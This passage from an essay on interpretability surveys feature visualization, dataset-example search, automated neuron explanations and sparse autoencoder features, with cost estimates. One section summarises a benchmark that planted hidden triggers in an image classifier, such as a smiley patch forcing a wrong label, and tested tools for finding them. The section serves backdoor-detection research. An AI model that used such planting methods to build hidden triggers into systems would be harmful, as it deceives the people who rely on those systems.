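where β sets how strongly the activation counts. Suppose one image is 100 times as common as another, but the rarer one activates the unit by 3 more. With β = 1, the rarer image gains a factor of e³, about 20, and remains less likely. With β = 2 it gains a factor of about 400 and becomes four times as likely as the common one. Zhou and colleagues draw pictures from such a distribution by steering a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a picture step by step.

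An image with zero probability under p also has zero probability under q, whatever the value of β. In the worked example, every photograph of a ball also shows grass, so every picture of a ball drawn from q would too. A method that stays closer to natural images can reveal less about how the network behaves on other images.

### Behaviour that no available photograph triggers

Sometimes a researcher needs to know about that outside behaviour. A classifier might have a fault that appears only when an image contains a particular object or pattern, and a corpus search will miss it if the corpus contains no such image. Optimization isn't limited to images in the corpus. The theorems are also less of an obstacle here, because the researcher needs only one input that triggers the fault, not a prediction of the unit's response to every image. Anyone can check that the input triggers the fault by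 running the network on it.

Stephen Casper, who had asked why researchers needed optimized images when they had photographs, tested optimized images on this task. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues planted 12 faults in a ResNet-50 by training it further on ImageNet with a small share of the images or labels altered. Each fault makes the network give a particular wrong answer when an image contains a trigger. Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley that makes the network answer "bullfrog". Four were visual styles, such as the texture of jellybeans. The last four were ordinary objects, such as a fork that makes the network answer "cicada". The patches and styles worked on 82% to 100% of test images, and the objects on 31% to 43%. Accuracy on normal images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

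Casper and colleagues then made pictures with nine tools, none of which had access to examples of the triggers. They showed each tool's ten best pictures for each fault to 100 people, who had to pick the trigger from eight options. Another 100 people saw the pictures from all nine tools together. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

The best tool helped people find the right trigger 49% of the time on average, and no tool worked for the styles. The 2017 procedure showed no convincing success, and pictures of hidden units that contribute to the wrong answer were less useful than pictures of the output unit. People did best when they saw all the tools' pictures together, though the advantage was not statistically significant.

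One of the better tools adjusts an image generator to produce a patch that makes the network give the wrong answer when pasted into varied photographs. A related tool, SNAFUE, then searches for real image patches that produce similar activations inside the network and keeps those that fool it most effectively. This also combines optimization with corpus search, but optimization comes first and determines what to search for.

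The benchmark doesn't directly show that these tools beat dataset examples, because it didn't include an ordinary corpus search. Such a search would miss the smiley patch unless the corpus already contained images with it, but it might well find the fork, since ImageNet contains photographs of forks and the altered network classifies some of them as cicadas. The patches are therefore a clearer case for optimization than the everyday objects.

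*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that an improved patch generator beat the 49% record in a follow-up competition. Entrants also looked for four secret triggers (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant), and two of the five entries found all four. Across the benchmark and the competition, people could find every patch and every everyday object with at least one tool, but they could not find the styles.

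One team in the competition found that maximizing a class's score mostly brought out the ordinary features of the class, which hid the weaker trigger. An image optimized for "cicada", for example, tends to show a cicada. This suggests why the usual form of feature visualization works poorly on such faults. Several other entries penalized images that looked like the target class, so the optimizer had to find another way to produce the answer.

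One of the two entries that found all four secret triggers generated no images. Its method, described in *TextCAVs* (2024), uses CLIP to turn a word into a direction in the classifier's activations, then measures how much a small step in that direction raises a class's score. A user can test "spoon" without a photograph of one. But a person or a language model has to think of the word first, whereas optimization can produce a pattern that nobody has thought to name.

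Both entries that found all four triggers also compared the faulty network with a clean one. A researcher looking for a fault that arose by accident in training would usually have no clean copy. Casper and colleagues add that networks tend to learn planted triggers unusually strongly, so real faults may be considerably harder to find.

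## Language models and the problem of optimizing text, 2018 to 2023

All the methods for optimizing images change the picture in small steps. This suits pixels because a digital photograph usually stores each colour value as one of 256 levels, and neighbouring levels look nearly the same. Rounding an optimized picture to those levels therefore does little harm. Tokens have no such levels, so although the vocabulary of BERT, Google's early language model, has 30,522 tokens, none of them is a small step from "horse" toward "motorcycle".

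A language model's first step replaces each token with a list of numbers, its embedding, and every later step is continuous. A researcher can therefore still compute a gradient, which measures how a small change to an embedding would affect a unit's activation. But BERT's embeddings have 768 coordinates, and only 30,522 points in that space correspond to tokens. A small step away from a token's embedding almost always ends at a point that doesn't correspond to any token.

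Suppose embeddings have just two coordinates, x and y, and the vocabulary has three words: "cat" at (0.2, 0.95), "dog" at (0.95, 0.2) and "pet" at (0.4, 0.4). A unit computes

a = max(0, x + y − 1).

Among vectors of length 1 or less, (0.71, 0.71) has the highest activation, 0.41. It lies between "cat" and "dog" and isn't a word. Rounding it to the nearest word gives "pet", which has an activation of 0. "Cat" and "dog" are further away, but either would have given 0.15. With three words, one can try them all, but a passage of ten BERT tokens has about 7 × 10⁴⁴ possibilities.

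### Early attempts

In *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) tried several ways to optimize text for a small model called Imaginet, which they trained on 566,435 image captions. One half predicts the next word of a caption, and the other predicts visual features of the scene. When they optimized the embeddings directly, the optimized embeddings had an average cosine similarity of only 0.24 with the nearest real word's embedding. Replacing each optimized embedding with its nearest real word gave lower activations than searching the corpus did.

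Their best method keeps a probability for every word at each position and feeds the model the corresponding weighted average of embeddings. Ordinary optimization can settle on a blend, such as half "pizza" and half "sandwich". To prevent this, they used the Gumbel softmax, which replaces each probability pᵢ with

pᵢ′ ∝ exp((log pᵢ + gᵢ)/τ),

where gᵢ is random noise and τ is a temperature that falls slowly during the search. Without the noise, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 stay the same at τ = 1 but become 0.98 and 0.02 at τ = 0.1, so the blend turns into a word. The noise lets the less likely word win some of the time, which gives the search a chance to try both before it settles.

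This method beat corpus search in both halves of the model. The phrases it produced look like this:

| Neuron | Best phrase by corpus search | Activation | Optimized phrase | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No. 315, visual half | pizza a sandwich and appetizers | 48.4 | fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas | 64.5 |
| "race", language half | finish line at a horse | 9.5 | horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they | 13.3 |
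| "left", language half | a giraffe looks to its | 10.6 | fest stares stares to their | 13.2 |

The misspellings in the optimized phrases come from the model's vocabulary. The phrases still contain information that the captions don't. Real captions are full of words like "a" and "and", so corpus search would suggest that the visual half uses them. The optimized phrases for that half rarely include such words, which suggests that it doesn't respond to them. In the phrases for the language half, "to their" still appears before "left", a sign that the model had learned some syntax. The "race" neuron also responds to motorcycles, although its best caption mentions only a horse. *Feature Visualization* had claimed the same advantages for images a year earlier.

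The optimized phrases in the seven published examples activated their neurons only 16% to 43% more than the best captions did, whereas optimized images could activate neurons ten times as much as the best photographs. Poerner and colleagues also assumed that a higher activation makes a better representation, and later experiments with people gave good reason to doubt this for images. Optimized phrases can also be hard to interpret. One puts "fangs" next to "calzone", and a reader may not be able to work out why.

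In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) dropped the requirement that the optimized input be a word. They optimized a single input vector for each of 924 neurons in BERT, then compared it with every word in the vocabulary. The optimized vectors produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.3 for the best real word, though they were only about 1.3 times as long as word embeddings. Their average cosine similarity to the nearest word was 0.12. For comparison, "sofa" has a cosine similarity of 0.67 to "couch" and 0.15 to "unit". For 99.7% of the neurons, the nearest word was not the word that activated the neuron most.

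Baeumel and colleagues concluded that words are a poor guide to these neurons, because even the best word produces only about 3% of the activation that an optimized vector can. But no text produces such a vector, so the other 97% may be of little use for understanding what BERT does with text. They also tested only single words, and a neuron that needs a phrase to activate strongly would respond weakly to all of them. Optimizing for 250 to 450 neurons at once did produce vectors close to words, which suggests that BERT spreads a word's meaning over many neurons.

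By 2021, optimized images could be made on a laptop. *CNN feature visualization in 50 lines of code* (2021), a course project, took about a minute to produce one that recognizably matched a picture on OpenAI Microscope. A commenter asked whether one could also find probable text that strongly activates a single neuron. The reply was that discrete input is an obstacle, but that one could try training a language model to write such text, with the activation as its reward. Cardoso and colleagues still give discreteness as the main reason researchers have made little use of feature visualization on language models. Later algorithms do cope with it, though, by using the gradient only to shortlist new tokens and then testing each one.

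### Reading real text instead

Corpus search avoids the problem because every input it considers is already text. Its results are also easier to use than photographs, which don't mark the part that activated the neuron. A language model's neuron has an activation at each token, so a page can show a passage with the active tokens in colour. The colour shows where the neuron responded but not always why. For example, the activation at "stop" may depend on a "don't" just before it.

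Anthropic's first papers on transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, did not require interpreting neurons. They studied small models with only attention layers, which move information between tokens. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains that such a model can be described without its intermediate activations. This doesn't work for MLP layers, which contain most of a language model's neurons and apply a nonlinear function to each neuron's summed input. To understand those layers, researchers had to find out what the neurons respond to. *Softmax Linear Units* used dataset examples for this and reports no comparison with optimized text.

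"Softmax Linear Units" (2022) tested whether a different nonlinear function would make neurons easier to interpret. The function, SoLU, multiplies each value by its softmax, so large values suppress small ones. For example, (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). To compare models with and without SoLU, some of the researchers judged 60 neurons from each of 11 models, without knowing which model a neuron came from. They typically saw 20 passages per neuron, each a few paragraphs long, with the activations marked in shades of red. They had one or two minutes to decide whether a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. SoLU raised the share of neurons that passed from about 35% to about 60% in models of up to 40 layers, but only from 33% to 42% in the largest model, which had 64 layers.

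It's hard to imagine making such quick judgments with phrases like those from Imaginet. But Elhage and colleagues pointed out a weakness in these judgments. The evaluators saw passages in which the neuron was active, and saw cases where it stayed inactive only if they occurred in the same passages. A neuron that responds to only some kinds of music would look like a neuron for music in general. In a note added after publication, the researchers were more pessimistic about the whole measure, because the strongest examples show only how a neuron behaves when it activates strongly. They had hoped this would also indicate how it behaves otherwise, but later experiments made that seem less likely.

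Researchers had better evidence for a few neurons in a model with a single layer, where a neuron's weights show directly which next tokens it makes more likely. One neuron was active on base64, which encodes data as strings of mixed letters and digits. Its weights made more such strings more likely and common English words less likely. Researchers could interpret the neuron from dataset examples and confirm the interpretation with its weights, without having to construct an input.

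### Explanations written by GPT-4

The language model GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons in its MLP layers, so a person spending one minute on each would need more than 5,000 hours to examine them all. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to explain the neurons instead. This work started automated interpretability, and researchers later applied the same procedure to SAE features.

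The researchers first ran a large sample of GPT-2 XL's training text through the model to find the excerpts that most activated each neuron. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) reports that the sample held 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each, and that the five with the highest activations went into the prompt. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) instead gives 50,000 excerpts, with the top 20 going into the prompt. GPT-4 received these excerpts as a list of tokens, each with its activation, and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.

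GPT-4 then used only the explanation to predict the neuron's activation at each token in new excerpts. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Suppose a neuron responds to "stop" only when it is negated, and a four-token excerpt contains "stop" twice, but only the first is negated. The real activations are 0, 6, 0 and 0. From the explanation "the word *stop*", GPT-4 might predict 0, 10, 0 and 10, which gives a correlation of 0.58. From "*stop* when negated", it might predict 0, 10, 0 and 0, which gives a correlation of 1 because correlation ignores the overall scale.

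For a more demanding score, Bills and colleagues replaced the real activations in GPT-2 XL with the simulated ones and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The score is 1 if the predictions don't change and 0 if the result is as bad as replacing the neuron's activations with their average. This takes a lot of computing, so they mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

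"Language models can explain neurons in language models" (2023) used the excerpts that activated each neuron most strongly both to generate explanations and to score them. GPT-4 wrote better explanations from these excerpts than from random ones. Random excerpts were also awkward for scoring because many neurons are almost never active in them, so the paper reported some scores on a mixture of top and random excerpts.

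More than 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement, also titled *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. Scores fell in later layers and in larger models. Cammarata, who started the project, later said that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

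A low score can mean that the neuron has no simple description or that GPT-4 failed to find it, and there are signs of both. People wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did. Explanations also improved when Bills and colleagues used directions instead of individual neurons. They started from a random direction in layer 10, had GPT-4 explain it, used the gradient to adjust the direction so that its activations better matched the simulated ones, and repeated the process. The resulting directions scored 0.72 on average, compared with 0.15 for the layer's neurons. This method avoids the discreteness problem because it optimizes the direction instead of the text, but the model doesn't necessarily use the easily explained directions it finds.

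Cammarata now attributes much of the old result to the tools. The 2026 essay gives a preliminary estimate that about 90% of neurons in a newer model, Qwen3-32B, have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative sides separately. The essay cautions that this figure depends on what counts as "one thing" and how much weight weak activations get. The model, the tools and the standard all changed between the two estimates, so the estimates don't show how much each change contributed to the rise from 1.7%.

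### Testing explanations on written text

Explanations from top examples tend to be too broad. To test for this, Bills and colleagues wrote puzzles with invented neuron activations, so they knew the right answers. One invented neuron responds to language about stopping, but only when negated. In examples from *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, GPT-4 with the original prompt answered "verbs related to cessation or stopping" and missed the negation in all three attempts. With a simpler prompt, which gave the same examples as plain text followed by a list of the most active words, it was right every time. Across all 19 puzzles, though, the improvement was borderline statistically significant.

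Another remedy was to write new text. Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 suggest counterexamples to its own explanation, ran GPT-2 XL on them, and had GPT-4 revise the explanation based on the activations. This raised the scores. For the explanation "the word *stop*", a useful test would be a sentence such as "Please stop here". If the neuron did not activate, the explanation would be wrong. Such sentences are constructed inputs, but making them doesn't require a gradient, because the language model already writes fluent text and the explanation provides the topic.

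A related method, SASC, uses generated text for the score itself. As Atkinson and Feucht describe it, a language model writes text that fits the explanation, and the score is how many standard deviations higher the unit's activation is on this text than on unrelated text. On artificial units with known answers, SASC found the right description 88% of the time, but the corpus it searched came from the same data as the answers, which may have made the task easier.

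Generated text is limited by the generator's hypothesis about what the unit responds to. EleutherAI gives the example of a model that tests the explanation "stop" with sentences containing "don't stop" but never tries "won't stop". Gradient-based optimization needs no such hypothesis, and could in principle find a pattern that is missing from both the corpus and the generated text.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, used both generated and real text to audit 300 of the explanations that had scored 0.8 or more. They tested whether each neuron responds to everything its explanation covers by having GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each one into a sentence. Only 64% of these activated the neuron. A neuron for "days of the week", for example, responded to Wednesday but not to Thursday. They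 tested whether each neuron responds to anything else by searching a large corpus for text that activated it, and only 50% of that text fitted the explanation.

How could such explanations have scored so well? Huang and colleagues point out that each score rested on ten excerpts, five with top activations and five random ones. Take a neuron that responds only to "2000", with the explanation "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake shows up only if "2001" appears in an excerpt. If it appears in one random excerpt in 1,000, the chance of finding it among five is

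1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%.

So 99.5% of the time, the random excerpts would contain no evidence against the explanation. As with the ball on the tiled floor, one well-chosen input would be enough to decide whether the explanation is right. A later paper, *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (2025), looks for such inputs by choosing real sentences that closely resemble the positive examples.

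Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affect the model's answers as their explanations would suggest. If a neuron represents years, replacing its activation for one year with its activation for another should change how the model completes "The year after … is". They found no convincing evidence of such effects, possibly because a single neuron carries only a small part of the information. Neither dataset examples nor optimized text could have answered this question, since both show what activates a neuron and not what effect the neuron has on the model.

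### The same neuron in different corpora

Two years before Bills and colleagues published their explanations, Bolukbasi and colleagues gave the most serious warning about dataset examples. They found that the top sentences for BERT's neuron 221 were about song meanings in one corpus and historical dates in another. They also had people look for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether these were top examples or a random selection. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 14% of the randomly selected sets, so the patterns were real. But they also found one in 82% of the sets of top sentences for random directions in the model's activation space. A clear theme among a neuron's top sentences is therefore not evidence that the neuron has a meaning of its own.

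Their explanation is geometric. BERT turns each sentence into a point in a space of 768 dimensions, and a neuron's activation is the point's position along one axis. Similar sentences lie close together, and each corpus occupies its own region, distinct enough that a simple classifier could usually identify a sentence's corpus from its point. In a two-dimensional example where the neuron's activation is the first coordinate, questions about songs might lie around (5, 8), further along the first axis than anything else on Quora, and sentences with dates around (5, −8), further than anything else in Wikipedia. Searching either corpus for the sentences that activate the neuron most would return a tight cluster with an obvious theme. But the two clusters are 16 units apart and share only a first coordinate of 5, so each theme comes from the part of the space where the search happened to end.

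A few unusual sentences make this worse. A Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten for 56 neurons, and the most outlying 1% of Quora sentences accounted for 48% of all top-ten places. But removing these outliers did not eliminate the illusion. Annotators probably added to it, since some reported patterns about three times as often as others.

Some meanings did hold across corpora. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences in each corpus into five groups by activation and checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. In any single corpus, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, against 1.7% by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed it in all four corpora, though this is still far more than chance would produce across all four. So BERT does have directions with a consistent meaning, but looking at only one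 corpus makes them seem much more common than they are.

The result may overstate the danger for other kinds of unit. The neurons in this study are coordinates of BERT's final output, and there is little reason to expect individual coordinates there, or in the residual stream, to mean anything. There is more reason to expect individual neurons in MLP layers, like those that Bills and colleagues studied, to be meaningful, but Elhage and colleagues took the warning seriously for those neurons too.

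Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend checking every interpretation on several corpora. The top examples from each corpus have to be listed separately, because a merged list can hide conflicts between corpora. When the researchers compared a neuron's top ten activations in two corpora, the ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the rest, all ten sentences from one corpus activated the neuron more strongly than all ten from the other, so a merged top ten would come entirely from the first. Optimized text isn't tied to any corpus, but it wouldn't automatically solve the problem, because a single extreme input can't show that a neuron has different associations in different regions.

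Examples from across a neuron's range of activations can also reveal behavior that the strongest examples conceal. Elhage and colleagues used such examples to study SoLU, an activation function that weakens activity spread over many neurons. A normalization step after SoLU can scale that activity up again. One of the researchers sorted about 1,000 examples for a neuron that responds to the words "left" and "right". After the normalization step, the weaker activations were much more likely to be unrelated to either word. The sorting was informal, and the researcher knew which examples were which, but the difference was large. Bricken and colleagues later made examples from the full range a standard part of their analysis.

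Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues write in *Beyond Top Activations* that crowdsourced evaluations of explanations still typically use only the highest-activating inputs, which makes their results unreliable. Including inputs with weaker activations requires no further pass over the corpus, since the search for the highest ones has already computed every activation. But it gives the reader, or the language model, more passages to get through, and those with weaker activations are usually harder to make sense of.

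## Sparse autoencoders and the cost of describing millions of features, 2023 to 2025

Researchers choose how many features a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has, so the number isn't limited by how many neurons the network has. In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues described a layer of 512 neurons with 4,096 features. Seven months later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained an SAE with 33,554,432 features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. Nobody can tune settings or check pictures by hand for that many features, so any method of illustrating them had to run unattended and use very little compute per feature.

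### What a feature page contains

Bricken and colleagues made a web page for every feature, as OpenAI had done for neurons with Microscope. Most of each page shows passages that activate the feature, with a coloured background behind each active token. The researchers drew the passages from 100 million tokens of the model's training data, using only ten tokens from each text, and printed each selected token with four tokens on either side. They grouped the passages by activation, from the maximum down to nearly zero, so readers see weak responses as well as strong ones.

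The rest of the page shows how the feature affects the model's output. It lists the next tokens that the feature makes more or less likely, which the researchers calculated from the weights. They also ran the model without the feature and underlined the tokens in each passage that the model then predicted better or worse.

One of the features responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate this feature. That share is 98% where the activation is above 5 and only 25% where the feature is barely active, so a list of top passages alone would have made the feature look more specific to Arabic than it is. A similar list for neurons would have missed Arabic almost entirely, since Bricken and colleagues found only one passage with Arabic script when they searched the neurons' top 20 passages.

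Dataset examples are better evidence about SAE features than about most neurons, because the features are rarely active. A typical feature in this dictionary is active on between one token in a thousand and one in a million, so Templeton and colleagues treat inactivity as normal and try to explain the activity. A few dozen passages can cover much of what such a feature responds to. A coordinate of BERT's output, by contrast, has a value for every sentence, and the ten sentences with the highest values show only one end of a continuous range.

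To describe features in bulk, Bricken and colleagues adapted the procedure that OpenAI had used on GPT-2's neurons. For each feature, they gave Claude 2 a set of 49 passages: ten from the highest range of activation, two from each of 12 other ranges, five chosen at random, and ten in which the tokens that usually activate the feature appeared in other contexts. For a feature that responds to "the" in writing about machine learning, those last ten would show "the" in writing about other subjects. They serve the same purpose as the ball on the tiled floor in the worked example, but the researchers found them in the corpus instead of constructing them.

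Claude then used its explanation to predict the feature's activation in 60 new passages, 20 of which were again near misses of this kind. Features scored significantly better than neurons on the rank correlation between predicted and real activations. In another test, Claude judged from the explanation whether a feature or neuron would make a given next token more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. A human rater who didn't know which units were features gave the median feature 12 points out of 14 and the median neuron 0, which meant that the rater couldn't form a hypothesis.

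As a control, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the model's weights at random, which destroyed whatever it had learned, and trained an SAE on the result. The median score for predicting activations was higher for the shuffled model's features than for the original model's. Many of the shuffled model's features respond to a single token, such as "span" or "file", and a description of such a feature is easy to write and apply. Clear dataset examples and an accurate explanation can therefore reflect patterns in the text instead of anything the model has learned. The next-token test did distinguish the two models, because the shuffled model's features scored no better than chance on it.

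### Larger models and public collections

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) appeared at about the same time and also used OpenAI's explanation scores to evaluate its features. By 2024, researchers usually presented an SAE feature by showing the passages that activated it most, along with a written explanation.

Templeton and colleagues printed passages from among the 20 that activated each feature most strongly, and linked to a larger random sample. For four features, they also had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations per feature from 0 to 3 for how well the text fitted the proposed description. The strongest activations nearly all fitted. The weaker ones showed how far each concept extended. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge responded weakly to similar bridges and other tourist attractions. A feature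 for transport infrastructure responded to trains, ferries and tunnels, but also to wormholes and, weakly, to mechanics' instructions about which through-holes to use. Searching only for the text that activated this feature most strongly would probably have missed the through-holes.

Two weeks after Anthropic's paper, OpenAI announced 16 million features for GPT-4 in *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) and released a website for browsing some of them. Only 65,536 features are available, about 0.4% of the total, according to a notice on the site quoted in Willison's *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4* (2024). The site shows their activations on the Pile, a public collection of text, rather than on OpenAI's own training data. Willison's favourite was feature 5140, which seemed to combine God's approval, telling a doctor about one's prescriptions, and passing information to the Admiralty. The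 passages on the page don't show whether the feature is really that mixed or has a clear meaning in text that the Pile lacks.

The website Neuronpedia collects such pages for publicly released SAEs, including Gemma Scope, a large set for Google's Gemma 2 models. Researchers can download its dataset examples and activation statistics automatically. Cardoso and colleagues chose SAE features as their test case partly because this data was already available, so they didn't have to search the corpus themselves.

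Language models write the site's explanations. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the default ones come from GPT-4o-mini, a small model, and that the site also has explanations by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It groups this approach with a 2024 method by Paulo and colleagues, in which a language model also summarizes strongly activating texts. To test the explanations, He and colleagues had another model write new texts from each one and checked whether the texts activated the feature. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the default explanations scored 21% and those by Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 40%; for a second layer, the scores were 28% and 49%. A good part of the failure therefore came from how the smaller model summarized its examples, though even the better explanations failed about half the time or more.

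### The cost of one pass

Corpus search has a large fixed cost and a tiny additional cost for each feature. Take Gemma 2 2B, which has 2.6 billion weights, and a corpus of 10 million tokens. Running a model on one token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight, so the whole corpus takes

2 × 2.6 billion × 10 million = 5.2 × 10¹⁶ operations.

If a GPU performs 60 trillion operations per second on this task, the pass takes about 870 seconds (14.5 minutes). Computing a feature's activation at one token takes another multiplication and addition for each of the 2,304 numbers in the model's activation vector. Over the corpus, this adds 4.6 × 10¹⁰ operations per feature, which take less than a thousandth of a second.

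Optimization needs almost no upfront computation, but researchers have to repeat it for every feature. Cardoso and colleagues report that a single run on Gemma 2 2B takes about 80 seconds on one A40 GPU.

| Units to describe | One pass over 10 million tokens | Optimization at 80 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 direction | 14 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 11 directions | 14 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 16,384 features | 15 minutes | 364 hours |
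| 33,554,432 features | 7.4 hours | 85 years |

The last row treats the 33.5 million features as if they belonged to Gemma 2 2B, but they come from Claude 3 Sonnet, whose size Anthropic has not published. Both methods would take longer on a larger model, because both consist mostly of running it. Counting only the 12 million or so features that were ever active in Templeton and colleagues' check would cut the 85 years to 30. No plausible correction would close the gap, and more complete dictionaries would widen it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new method shows how GPT-4 thinks in human-understandable concepts* reports OpenAI's view that covering everything GPT-4 represents might take billions or even trillions of features. At 80 seconds each, a billion would take about 2,500 GPU-years.

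For a handful of new directions, optimization is faster than searching a corpus. The assumed GPU could read about 920,000 tokens of ordinary text in the 80 seconds that one optimization takes, so optimization is faster whenever the corpus contains more than 920,000 tokens for each direction of interest. That means up to ten directions for a corpus of 10 million tokens, and up to 108 for the 100 million tokens that Bricken and colleagues used. A researcher who has just found one direction by some other method, and has no corpus results for it, would therefore save time by using optimization.

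Anyone who saves a layer's activation vectors during one pass over the corpus can later test a new direction in that layer without rerunning the model. At two bytes per number, one layer's vectors for 10 million tokens take up about 46 gigabytes. Reading the file takes 46 seconds at one gigabyte per second, and the arithmetic takes almost no time. Saving all 26 layers would take about 1.2 terabytes, which is manageable for a model of this size, but the total grows quickly with larger models and corpora. Saved vectors also help only with questions that are answerable from those layers. Cardoso and colleagues point out that corpus search takes far more computation for circuits and other collections of units.

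After the examples are found, a language model still has to read them and write an explanation for each feature. Checking the explanations thoroughly can cost more than finding the examples. Bricken and colleagues considered replacing the activations of 100,000 features with a language model's predictions to see how well the original model would work. They estimated that this would cost $12,500 to $25,000 for one text of 4,096 tokens at 2023 prices, or 12 to 25 cents per feature. Optimized inputs would not avoid this cost, because someone has to interpret them too.

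Collections of millions of features show dataset examples on every page because optimizing text for each feature would take too much computing time. But researchers also left optimized text out of their detailed studies of single features. Templeton and colleagues examined only a few features at length, and optimizing text for them would have taken 80 seconds each. These studies probably left it out more because text was difficult to optimize than because of the computing time, since usable methods were only just appearing in 2024.

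### What a corpus leaves out

Some features are too rare for the corpus. A feature that is active on one token in a million will be active about ten times in 10 million tokens, which is enough for a short list. If it is active on one token in 100 million, the chance of seeing it nowhere in the corpus is

(1 − 10⁻⁸)^(10⁷) ≈ 90%.

Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it was inactive on a sample of 10 million tokens, and 65% of the features in their largest SAE were dead. They expect better training to reduce the number, so most dead features are probably failures of training. But a working feature for something very unusual could also be inactive on the sample and be counted as dead. Bricken and colleagues, who used 100 million tokens, found 168 features that were never active and another 292 that were active on fewer than one in a million tokens. They left both groups out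 of their analysis, and they regard the very rare ones as products of SAE training that correspond to nothing in the model.

For a very rare feature, optimization looks faster than searching a dataset. Finding ten examples of a feature that occurs once in a billion tokens would require searching about 10 billion tokens. On the assumptions above, that takes ten days, as long as 10,800 optimizations. But the comparison holds only if the optimizer succeeds, and Cardoso and colleagues warn that its search can be very hard when a feature responds to a single word in the vocabulary.

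A rare concept may also have no feature. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. In a study of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, they found that an SAE with N active features tends to include a concept that occurs at least about once in N tokens. The largest SAE had about 12 million active features. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with about a billion. Optimization can't visualize the missing concept either, because it needs a direction to optimize for. The model may still represent the concept by combining broader features. For example, "large city that isn't a capital" and "in New York State" together identify New York City.

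Things that always occur together cause a different problem. Cardoso and colleagues note that if every text about some subject in the corpus is in French, the examples can't show whether a feature responds to the subject or the language, just as with the ball and the grass. With SAEs, the correlation can also affect the dictionary. Suppose a layer has one direction for balls and another at right angles to it for grass, and the two always appear together with strength 1. An SAE can represent this with two features, each with an activation of 1, for a total penalty of 2, or with one feature that points halfway between them, with an activation of √2, or 1.41. Both reconstruct the layer exactly, so training favors the single feature because its penalty is lower. That feature responds to both balls and grass, so an optimized input would correctly include both. But the input would give the wrong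 impression of the original model, which represents them separately.

Bricken and colleagues suspect that something like this happened in their own dictionaries. One of the larger ones has over a hundred features that respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different context, such as physics or mathematics. The model might represent the word and the context separately, and the penalty might push the SAE to merge them. The researchers think it more likely that the model itself partly combines them, because "the" in a physics text allows a more precise prediction of the next word than the two facts would separately.

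The dataset being searched may also lack the relevant text. Templeton and colleagues searched the Pile and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, instead of Anthropic's internal training data. They caution that neither includes the human-assistant conversations on which Anthropic had fine-tuned Claude. A feature specific to such conversations could look meaningless or inactive in the public text. This omission matters because most people want to understand how a chatbot behaves toward its users.

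Even when the corpus contains suitable text, its strongest example may activate a feature much less than other text could. He et al. describe a feature in Gemma 2 9B with a highest listed activation of 80.6. They connected it to Dart, a programming language, and a text written to fit that explanation reached 135.5, or 68% more. The text was a plausible sentence about a comment in a Dart file rather than gibberish. Neuronpedia's default explanation was about web development in general, and a text written to fit it had an activation of 0.

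### Inputs written by hand

Researchers made up for some of these gaps by writing their own inputs. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that was active on a short Python program with the variable "right" misspelled as "rihgt". They tried the same mistake in C and Scheme, and the feature was active there too. It was inactive on "rihgt" in an English sentence, so it wasn't a general detector of typing errors. It was active on a division by zero, which contains no misspelling, so it wasn't limited to typing errors in code either. It was also active on dataset examples with other mistakes, such as overflowing an array or adding a string to a number. The researchers concluded that the feature represents a broad range of errors in code, though probably not all of them.

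Another feature was active on the names of functions that add numbers. The researchers defined a function called "bar" that adds its inputs, and the feature was active on the name until they changed the plus sign to a multiplication sign. They then had "bar" call a second function that did the arithmetic, and the feature was active only if the second function added. When two programs differ in a single symbol, any difference in the feature's activity must come from that symbol, and a corpus seldom contains such pairs.

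These programs are easy to read, like the sentences GPT-4 wrote to test its explanations, but someone had to suspect that addition was involved before testing for it.

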